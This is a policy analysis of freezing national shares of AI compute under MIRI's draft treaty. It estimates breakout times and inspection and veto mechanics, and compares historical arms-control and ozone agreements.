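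A freeze could therefore help or hurt Europe, depending on its date. If the count took place in 2028, Europe would keep an 8% share that it would otherwise lose. A count today would hold it near 5%, close to its forecast share for 2031. Europe would lose much more from a freeze if it had ambitious plans to expand. Europe 2031 also describes a future in which European governments triple the continent's share to 15%, with about nine of the ten points coming from the United States. Large data centers take years to build, so most of that capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, and an earlier count would miss it.

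Countries with large plans and few chips have the most to lose from a freeze. The very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, more than 6% of the world total that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI data center operating in South Korea, so a freeze that counted only installed chips would keep its share near zero.

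Their plans also depend on American export rules. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed American licenses to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement, so an American cloud company can keep building in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can. These countries may go on hosting more chips without owning many of them.

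### How long does each case hold?

| Period | Likely change without an agreement | Source | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | The American lead over China grows | Epoch AI; McGuire, to 2027 | Export controls stay, and China imports few strong chips |
| 2028 to 2030 | Chinese output grows quickly but remains far behind | Epoch AI | Memory production expands, but China lacks advanced lithography |
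| To 2031 | China rises to 15% in gigawatts, and the United States has just under 70% | Europe 2031 | Companies finish most announced projects, and world growth slows |
| After 2031 | Unknown | No dated forecast | Chinese lithography, stacking and software decide the outcome |

None of these forecasts shows China overtaking the United States by 2031. China could do so later, but probably not at once, because the United States would still have all the chips it had already installed.

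Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow only about 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make extreme-ultraviolet machines fast enough. If no chips wear out, new ones would make up a fifth of the stock each year. Suppose China solved its manufacturing problems in 2031 and from then on received 60% of the world's new chips, while the United States received 30%. If China started with 15% of the world's AI compute and the United States with 69%, China would pass the United States in the fifth year, 2036. If a quarter of the old chips also wore out each year and had to be replaced, China would pass the United States in the third year, 2034.

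These dates assume an abrupt and very favorable change for China, so they are closer to the earliest plausible dates than to the likely ones, but they still fall before 2040. A freeze signed in 2027 could protect China's share for several years and then prevent the country from overtaking the United States in the 2030s. The Chinese government would have to weigh a fairly predictable loss in the next few years against a possible later gain whose timing is unknown.

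## What would a larger share of inspected compute be worth?

Under the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, extra chips would add little to a country's ability to train new models, because a thousand H100s can reach the limit in a month. They would be worth much more for running existing models. They would be worth most to a government that broke the agreement, and the draft's safeguards against violations are weakest for the United States and China, which have the most chips.

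### Who could train up to the limit?

Article IV of the draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In a typical run, an H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in 29 days. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which most governments and many companies could afford.

A country with a million H100s could in principle finish the same run in 42 minutes, but it would get the same model. It could also train many models at once. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 15.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 16,000 runs of the maximum size every month, and China had about 2.2 million, enough for 2,200. With that many runs, developers could look for better methods by trial and error.

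The draft removes most of the advantage of having a larger share of inspected compute. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it may use only methods on an approved list. The need for approval would therefore limit the number of runs long before the supply of chips did.

In effect, the American and Chinese governments would have a veto over training in every member country. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for three weeks would need approval from both. It would also have to report its training code and data to the technical body, which Article X requires to share everything it receives with the two governments. The company would not get to see American or Chinese methods in return.

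American developers would have to open their methods to Chinese inspectors too. The inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they could remember a good idea, so better methods would be hard to keep from the one rival that could use them. More chips wouldn't produce a better new model either. Both points support the admission by Scher and colleagues that their agreement would cede the American technological lead.

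Extra chips could still help under the draft's exemptions. The technical body may authorize larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless either government objects. Training a medical model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take a thousand H100s eight years, so only countries with tens of thousands of chips could make much use of such a permit.

### The models each country already has

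The limit applies to new models, and many existing ones are far above it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which is 500 times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them and train each one further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

A country with the best models on the day of signing would therefore keep them, while a country that was behind would have no legal way to train anything as good. This lead could outlast the lead in chips, because model files don't wear out as chips do.

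The gap is small when measured in time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. But followers normally close such a gap by training bigger models with better methods. If the agreement stopped both, a gap of half a year could last for decades. Countries with no AI developers of their own would be in much the same position as China, since they could download the same open models.

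### More copies of the same models

The draft lets countries run existing models as long as inspectors can tell that the chips aren't training new ones. Twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies, so the United States could do roughly seven times as much AI work as China with equally good models. The United States could also let each copy work longer on a hard problem, a method that has improved answers since OpenAI introduced its o-series models in 2024.

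Seven times as much work may be worth less than seven times as much, because people usually give AI the most valuable jobs first. But buyers hadn't run out of valuable jobs by May 2026. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year, even though global AI compute had tripled in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. The company agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center in Memphis and part of another.

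OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what a share of compute is worth in money. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had access to an average of about a million H100-equivalents, or $16,000 a year for each. One percentage point of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which would rent for $3.5 billion a year at that price. The 62-point gap between the United States and China would rent for almost $220 billion a year.

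An agreement would probably lower these figures. OpenAI's spending includes chips for research and training. If the agreement banned most of that work, those chips would become available for running models, and rents would fall. H100-equivalents also understate what newer chips are worth for running models. By Epoch AI's figures for AI agents, the average H100-equivalent could do about 75% more after a year.

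Scientists are using AI models much more than they did a year ago. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research. These numbers show that the models are useful, but they don't measure how much more science a country would get from twice as many chips. Scientists can also use models that run abroad, so a country with few chips could still share in the benefits.

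Armed forces are less likely to rely on a rival's data centers. They also care more about having more chips than the other side, because much of their work is a contest. If one country uses AI to look for flaws in software and another uses it to repair them, the country with seven times as many copies of the AI can search more programs or search the same ones more thoroughly.

Article VII allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks. Scher and colleagues intend this to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but recognize that other members may find the lighter inspection unfair. It would most help a country with many chips to spare for military sites.

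Running models could also become a way to develop new ones. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month. To enforce the draft's ban on research, inspectors would have to distinguish an agent improving a training method from one writing ordinary software. If they couldn't, any spare chip could be used to run agents that do the banned research, and the country with the most chips could run the most agents.

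### Do better methods make up for fewer chips?

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of this comes from cheaper chips. If all of it came from models needing less computing, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips could match the leader's present output in 11 months at the slowest rate and in less than four months at the fastest.

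The leader would have the same methods by then, so progress helps a follower most with jobs that need only a limited amount of computing. A government that wants to translate all its documents, for example, gains nothing from having more computing than the job takes, but a contest between two armed forces has no such limit.

The draft's research ban would cover better ways of running models as well as training them. If the ban worked, a country with few chips couldn't rely on those chips becoming more productive and would have to get more of them. The ban would therefore make the distribution of chips matter more.

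### How long would a breakout take?

Suppose a government ignores the limit and trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times what the draft allows. The largest AI data center by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceX's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the run would take 26 days.

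China has no site of comparable size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. It is one of the largest in China, though two others probably match or slightly exceed it. The same run would take 357 days at Horinger.

The Horinger figure comes largely from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone with too few cooling towers for AI chips. Colored ghosts in some images suggested that fans were turning and the buildings were in use. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000,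 so the run would take between seven months and a little over two years.

The table shows how the result changes with other groups of chips, and with a run ten times as large.

| Chips in use | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 26 days | 260 days |
| Colossus 2, as expected in early 2027 | 1,824,000 | 16 days | 159 days |
| Colossus 1 and 2 together | 1,388,000 | 21 days | 208 days |
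| Horinger | 81,000 | 357 days | 9.8 years |
| Horinger, as expected in early 2028 | 141,000 | 205 days | 5.6 years |
| Horinger and two sites of the same size | 243,000 | 119 days | 3.3 years |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | 2.2 million | 13 days | 132 days |
| All AI chips in the United States, end of 2025 | 15.8 million | 2 days | 18 days |

The last two rows are unrealistic because a country can't yet use all its chips for one run, but they show how much the time needed depends on whether separate sites can work together. China would need about a year if it could use only one site, but two weeks if it could combine everything it had. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older Memphis site at 276,000 H100-equivalents, and that site should be easier to link to Colossus 2 because they are in the same city. The draft's ban on research into training across scattered sites would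 hold China back more than the United States, which already has over a million H100-equivalents in one place.

A breakout could be slower for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that a whole data center may not be available for a single run. Three companies use Colossus 2, so the government would first have to take it over. Blablová and Rahman found the software for Chinese chips unstable and badly documented, so the chips may do less useful work than their specifications suggest. If they worked at half the assumed rate, a breakout at Horinger would take almost two years.

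Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and better use of each chip, which would cut training times to about 10 days at Colossus 2 and 145 days at Horinger. If methods also kept improving in secret at the historical rate of threefold a year, then after two years Horinger could train an equally capable model in 40 days.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train superintelligence. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is only about twice the size of Grok 4's, so a project might need a much larger run and many experiments beforehand. That would favor the country with more chips. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take Colossus 2 most of a year, which might leave others time to react. The same run would take Horinger a decade on its own, so it would hardly be a threat.

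A government would also need chips to run whatever it had built. Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies of a new system as Horinger could.

### Can inspectors stop the country with the most chips?

Inspectors would probably notice a prohibited run at a declared facility quickly, because Article VII provides for continuous monitoring. A government could expel them, but that would also raise the alarm. The value of that warning depends on how much time is left before the run finishes. The draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself. After that, a run at Colossus 2 would need another three weeks, and a run at Horinger almost another year.

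Inspectors could also order chips to be switched off if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. The United States would lose more than any other country from such an order, but it could veto it. China could also veto an order to switch off its own chips, but no other country could.

Inspecting a secret site would require a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that a government hasn't declared or is suspected of misusing. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China had both agreed to the visit. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, while Malaysia or France could not. Each country would also face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, however many data centers it had.

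American chips may be easier to hide than Chinese ones because they need less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site uses 170 megawatts for its computers, or one megawatt per 480 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, in the United States, gets about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A secret 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could hold almost 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's chips, but fewer than 5,000 with Horinger's.

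### Switching chips off from a distance

Article VII also mentions devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Either of the two largest chip holders could veto a shutdown, so the devices would be effective only against smaller countries.

Scher and colleagues describe an alternative they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China would install killswitches in each other's data centers. Either country could then permanently shut off the other's chips without asking anyone. The killswitches would work against a leader as well as a follower. They would also put about seven times as much American computing at risk as Chinese, and Washington might worry about false alarms or hackers.

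National custody makes any such switch less reliable, because a government that controls the building can expel the inspectors and give its engineers time alone with the hardware. Scher and colleagues also suggest putting important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. This might be a stronger safeguard, but those chips would no longer be in national custody.

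### A year's notice

Under Article XV, a government must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and during that year it must hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking machines. A government that obeyed would have nothing left to break out with, whatever share of inspected compute it had held.

The United States would have the most to hand over. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price the American stock at the end of 2025 was worth around $500 billion. A government might stay in the agreement to avoid losing that much. But if it had already decided to race for superintelligence, it would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed.

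If both governments gave notice and started training on the same day, Colossus 2 would finish with 11 months of the notice period left, while Horinger would finish in the last two weeks. The rule therefore gives other countries more warning of a Chinese breakout than of an American one, at least if each government uses a single site.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

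### Using force

Article XII is the only one of these safeguards that a member can use without the violator's consent. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data center. It should try sanctions and other pressure first, unless there is no time. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

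The same rule applies to everyone, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country would carry greater risks. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Under the draft, members should not treat a justified attack as aggression, but a government already breaking the agreement could easily ignore that provision too.

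An attacker would also have to disable a larger fraction of American chips than of Chinese ones. To make a run of 10²⁷ FLOP take at least a year, the attacker would have to leave the violator with no more than about 79,000 H100-equivalents that can work together. If the violator could combine all its sites, that would mean disabling 96% of China's chips or 99.5% of America's. If the violator could use only one site at a time, the attacker would have to hit every site of that size or larger. Colossus 2 is easy to find, but the United States has two other sites that use about as much power, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Abilene, Texas.

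Destroying all AI chips in advance would make a breakout much slower. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, so others would have plenty of time to intervene. Destroying the chips would also end the American lead in them. The researchers rejected the idea because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI models, and because they expect good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough. That willingness is most reliable when the violator is a small country.

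### What is a share worth when the agreement ends?

The agreement could also end lawfully. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and governments have set up a development project under global monitoring. National shares would then matter less if one shared project did the most advanced training. But if each country went back to training its own models, the country with the most compute could start bigger runs on the first day.

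After ten or twenty years, its lead would depend on how the agreement had shared out replacements for today's chips.

If the agreement instead collapsed after a year or two, both sides would race with much the same chips they had declared. In the time Horinger needed for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Colossus 2 could complete almost 14, or a single run nearly 14 times as large. A government can accept a smaller share at the start if it expects the agreement to last, but if it expects an early collapse, it will bargain hard for every chip, even if the limits on training would keep it from using most of them while the agreement held.

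## How did earlier limits on unequal holdings fare?

Two treaties held rival powers to unequal numbers of weapons. One was in force for 13 years and the other for five. Agreements on nuclear weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer have lasted for decades, but neither was meant to permanently fix each country's share. The fifth case, an American rule on AI chips, was abandoned in 2025 before anyone had to comply with it.

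| Agreement or rule | What it fixed | Baseline | Who was behind | What they got | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Fleets of November 1921, including some unfinished ships | Japan, France and Italy | Limits on American building and on bases in the Pacific | 1923 to 1936 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Launchers built or under construction in mid-1972 | The United States | No limits on warheads or bombers | 1972 to 1977 |
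| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Which members may have nuclear weapons | Tests before January 1, 1967 | All but five countries | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Since 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production and use of ozone-damaging chemicals | 1986, or 1995 to 1997 for developing countries | Developing countries | Ten more years, and later money | Since 1989 |
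| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chip exports, and where some companies put their chips | Exports from January 1, 2025 | Most countries | Easier licensing for some buyers | Never enforced |

### Battleships at 5:5:3

The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies is 5:5:3.

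These ceilings applied to the ships that would eventually replace the existing fleets. Until then, each country could keep the ships on an agreed list. Japan's list came to 57% of the American tonnage, so the 60% ceiling let Japan catch up slightly.

The American delegation based its proposal on the fleets of November 1921, counting ships under construction. This led to a dispute over the *Mutsu*, a battleship that Japan considered finished but the Americans did not. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones.

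Many Japanese naval officers wanted 70% of American strength and thought 60% too little to defend the country. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to limit their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The list of ships to be scrapped supports his reasoning, since it suggests Japan would probably have fallen further behind without a treaty. It includes 13 unfinished American ships but only six unfinished Japanese ones, along with eight that Japan had planned but not started.

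The United States also promised Japan not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have been far from a well-defended port, which made Japan's 60% worth more in its own waters.

With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a new capital ship for ten years. After that, each country could replace its ships once they were 20 years old, on a timetable that ended in 1942 with 15 ships each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan. This is the same rule as letting each country replace only its own worn-out chips, and it would have preserved the ratio between their fleets for as long as the treaty lasted.

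The trailing countries never accepted that the ratio described their proper place. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the figures didn't reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and couldn't be extended to other kinds of ship. The second point mattered because the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit their number, and the naval powers were soon competing to build them.

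A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan. It gave Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. But it also postponed the replacement of capital ships until after 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japanese naval officers were furious, although the new terms were better than the earlier 60%. Later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister who had defended the treaty.

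In 1934 Japan asked for a common ceiling for the largest navies. When it didn't get one, it gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty ended for everyone on December 31, 1936. The unequal ratio wasn't Japan's only reason for withdrawing. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and was leaving the League of Nations, so its government might have abandoned a fairer treaty as well.

Battleships are a poor model for how long chips last, since a battleship could serve for 20 years. If a quarter of the world's remaining chips wore out each year, a ten-year ban on new ones would leave about 6% of the original stock. Battleships also had no civilian use. The treaty could forbid countries to prepare merchant ships for heavy guns in peacetime, but a chip used to answer customers' questions can be switched to military work without alteration.

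Leaving the naval treaties was also easier than leaving a chip agreement would be. Japan had its own shipyards, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty limit had been 35,000 tons. China and the United States both rely on foreign suppliers for chips, so neither could build up as freely after leaving.

### More warheads on the same missiles

The 1972 Interim Agreement, produced by the first round of US-Soviet arms control talks (SALT I), froze both countries' land-based and submarine missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union 2,358, or 38% more.

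The freeze counted launchers under construction as well as finished ones. It also let the United States and the Soviet Union replace some launchers with ones of another type. The United States, for example, could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710 if it retired 54 old land-based ones, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

American officials accepted the lower number for much the same reason as Katō. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the signing, points out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The freeze would stop the existing Soviet lead from growing. The notes were meant to persuade, but they concede that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more anyway.

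The United States could also accept fewer launchers because its missiles were better. It was fitting them with several warheads each. According to the notes, this was expected to raise the number of warheads on one class of land-based missile from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement limited neither warheads nor bombers, so both countries could keep enlarging their forces. They also didn't agree on mobile land-based missiles. Soviet negotiators argued that a freeze shouldn't cover weapons that neither side had yet.

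The US Senate still disliked the unequal numbers. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, though both governments said they would continue to observe it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal ceilings, but the United States never ratified it.

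In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers, but its better missiles compensated for that. China would have no such compensation in a chip freeze, because it has both fewer chips and weaker ones.

Launchers were also easier to count than chips. Satellites could see missile silos, so the two countries needed no inspectors on the ground. Each country built its own missiles, so neither could stop the other from replacing old ones, whereas the United States can stop China from replacing old foreign-made chips.

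### The nuclear powers of 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fixes which countries count as nuclear-weapon states and does not cap their arsenals. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify this.

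The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a bomb before January 1967. Governments signed it in July 1968, 18 months after that cutoff, so no country could rush to meet it. The date still had large effects. China qualified because it had held its first test in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff, while India, which had a serious nuclear program but no bomb, did not.

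India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government argued that the treaty imposed strict duties on countries without nuclear weapons while the five that had them could go on building more. India tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, but under the treaty's definition it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It got some of the benefits of membership without joining in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with it.

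The treaty offered the other countries two things. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share the technology. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through separate decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow. China more than doubled its arsenal between 2015 and 2025, which the treaty doesn't forbid.

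For the first 25 years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons had some leverage because the treaty had an end date. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, so they can no longer threaten to let it expire. In return they got stronger reviews every five years, a commitment to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

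Almost every country has nevertheless stayed in the nuclear treaty. One likely reason is that most governments didn't want nuclear weapons enough to pay for them, and felt safer if their neighbors had none. Governments are more likely to want AI chips, which are useful to hospitals, banks and universities as well as to armies. The treaty can also allow reactors while forbidding bombs. Inspectors of chips would have to look at the work being done, because the same machine can do both permitted and prohibited work.

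The central prohibition in MIRI's draft is more equal than the nuclear one because it applies to everyone, but the American and Chinese vetoes are closer to the nuclear model.

### Ten more years for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the five that began with unequal holdings and then removed the inequality, which it did by getting rid of the holdings. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

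Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and used 1986 as the baseline for CFCs. Industrial countries had to freeze production and use at about the 1986 level, then halve both by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments sped up the cuts and required these countries to stop producing and using CFCs almost completely by 1996. As with the nuclear treaty, the baseline year had already passed, so no company could produce more to earn its country a larger allowance.

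Limits based on past production favor countries that industrialized early. In 1986 Americans used more than a kilogram of ozone-depleting chemicals per person, while people in India used very little. The Montreal Protocol therefore let developing countries delay each limit by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. For China, that threshold came to more than 300,000 tonnes a year, about as much as the United States used in 1986. Developing countries' baseline became their average for 1995 to 1997, which gave them time to grow first.

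A special clause let a country add the output of unfinished factories if they were under construction or contract before September 1987, its laws already provided for them, and it finished them by the end of 1990. Negotiators wrote the clause for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants.

China and India joined only after the industrial countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out less attractive. Every country has now joined, and they have phased out almost all of the chemicals the original agreement covered. But in 2018 scientists reported that someone was still releasing a banned CFC, and traced much of it to eastern China.

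The extra time worked because every country would soon stop using CFCs, so one that used a tenth as much as another in 1990 had no lasting disadvantage. Under proposals for national custody, countries could keep their chips indefinitely, so an initial difference could still matter 20 years later. Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs, and nothing comparable exists for AI chips. Having more refrigerants than a rival also gave a country little power over that rival.

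### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered AI chips themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused them.

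Every other country got the same allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Yemen. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the amount as 790 million units of "total processing performance", an American regulatory measure of a chip's arithmetic capacity. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the rule by the think tank CSIS, this equals 49,901 H100s and had to last through 2027.

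Buyers could get chips outside the national limit. An order for up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents needed no license and didn't count toward it. A company from one of these countries could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. To qualify, it would have to meet strict security standards and end its dependence on Chinese chips and networking equipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that chips under such an allowance wouldn't count toward the host country's limit.

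American cloud companies could apply for a broader authorization to build data centers in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. They could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The text reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* applies these limits only to companies that hold the authorization, and counts all chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

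The rule treated American companies very differently from the countries that hosted their chips. Google, for example, owned about a quarter of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With the authorization, it could have put 7% of its own, or about 385,000, in Malaysia, nearly eight times Malaysia's national allocation.

The rule's minimum percentages wouldn't have frozen the American share. They were close to the shares in data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, which showed over 50% of AI data center capacity in the United States and more than 75% in the United States and its 18 allies together. But by the customs data, the United States now has 72% of AI compute, so companies could have moved a lot of it abroad before reaching the 50% minimum.

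The national allocations were much more restrictive, because they were fixed quantities in a growing market. A country's allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents would have fallen from 0.23% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 to 0.09% a year later, if the stock grows to 57 million. CSIS makes the same complaint by converting the allocation into about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That conversion exaggerates the loss, because each newer chip does more work and the allocation's total computing power is unchanged.

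Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS reports a projection that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half suitable for Nvidia's most advanced chips. The national allocation would have filled about 50 megawatts, or 3% of that half, assuming roughly 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s. Only companies with their own authorizations could have filled the rest. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

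Some governments objected to their place in the ranking as well as to the numbers. Poland and the Baltic states were outside the group of 18, although all are members of NATO. CSIS argues that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed in AI is very different from telling it that it isn't allowed to try. It expected some of these countries to build a modest AI industry of their own or turn to open models, many of them Chinese. Nobody can check this prediction, because the rule never took full effect. The rule would have benefited a few countries, particularly in the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had previously needed a license for any advanced chip.

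Nvidia and other companies opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. The Trump administration abandoned it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

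These objections are hard to separate from the change of president. A new administration that disliked its predecessor's policies could drop this one freely, since no foreign government had signed it or given up anything for it. Nor did it have to repeal the rule straight away. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although officials had orders not to enforce it. The government formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, in the same regulation that put new licensing requirements on Malaysia and four other countries.

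This case involves the right technology, but the United States set limits for others without an agreement and accepted none on its own total. Under a custody agreement, China and other countries could at least inspect American data centers and hold American companies to the same training limit. It would also need more governments' consent, so it would be harder to conclude and harder for one president to cancel.

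### What did the cases have in common?

Both weapons freezes began when the trailing country expected to fall further behind. In 1922 Japan faced a larger American building program, and in 1972 the United States had no plans to match Soviet launchers. Japan pressed for equal limits after 12 years, and the US Congress did so after four months. Malaysia's capacity, by contrast, was growing very quickly in 2025, so the country had little to gain from a limit.

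Without an agreement, China's share of AI compute is likely to fall at first, so China might likewise accept a freeze now and demand better terms later. Two freezes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a trailing country can sign one without permanently accepting its position.

In all four treaties, the countries with less got concessions instead of a larger allowance. Japan got limits on Pacific bases, the United States kept its freedom to add warheads, countries without nuclear weapons got access to reactors, and developing countries got money and extra time to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The value of these concessions depended on how definite they were. The ozone fund paid out and the Pacific bases stayed unfortified while the treaty lasted, but countries without nuclear weapons are still waiting for disarmament.

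Negotiators also made allowances for unfinished projects. The naval treaty let the United States complete two named battleships, SALT I counted launchers under construction, and the Montreal Protocol counted certain unfinished factories. A Gulf state with half-built data centers could cite all three. But the naval clause covered only particular ships, and the ozone clause covered only factories with contracts and a completion date, so neither would help a government that had only announced its plans.

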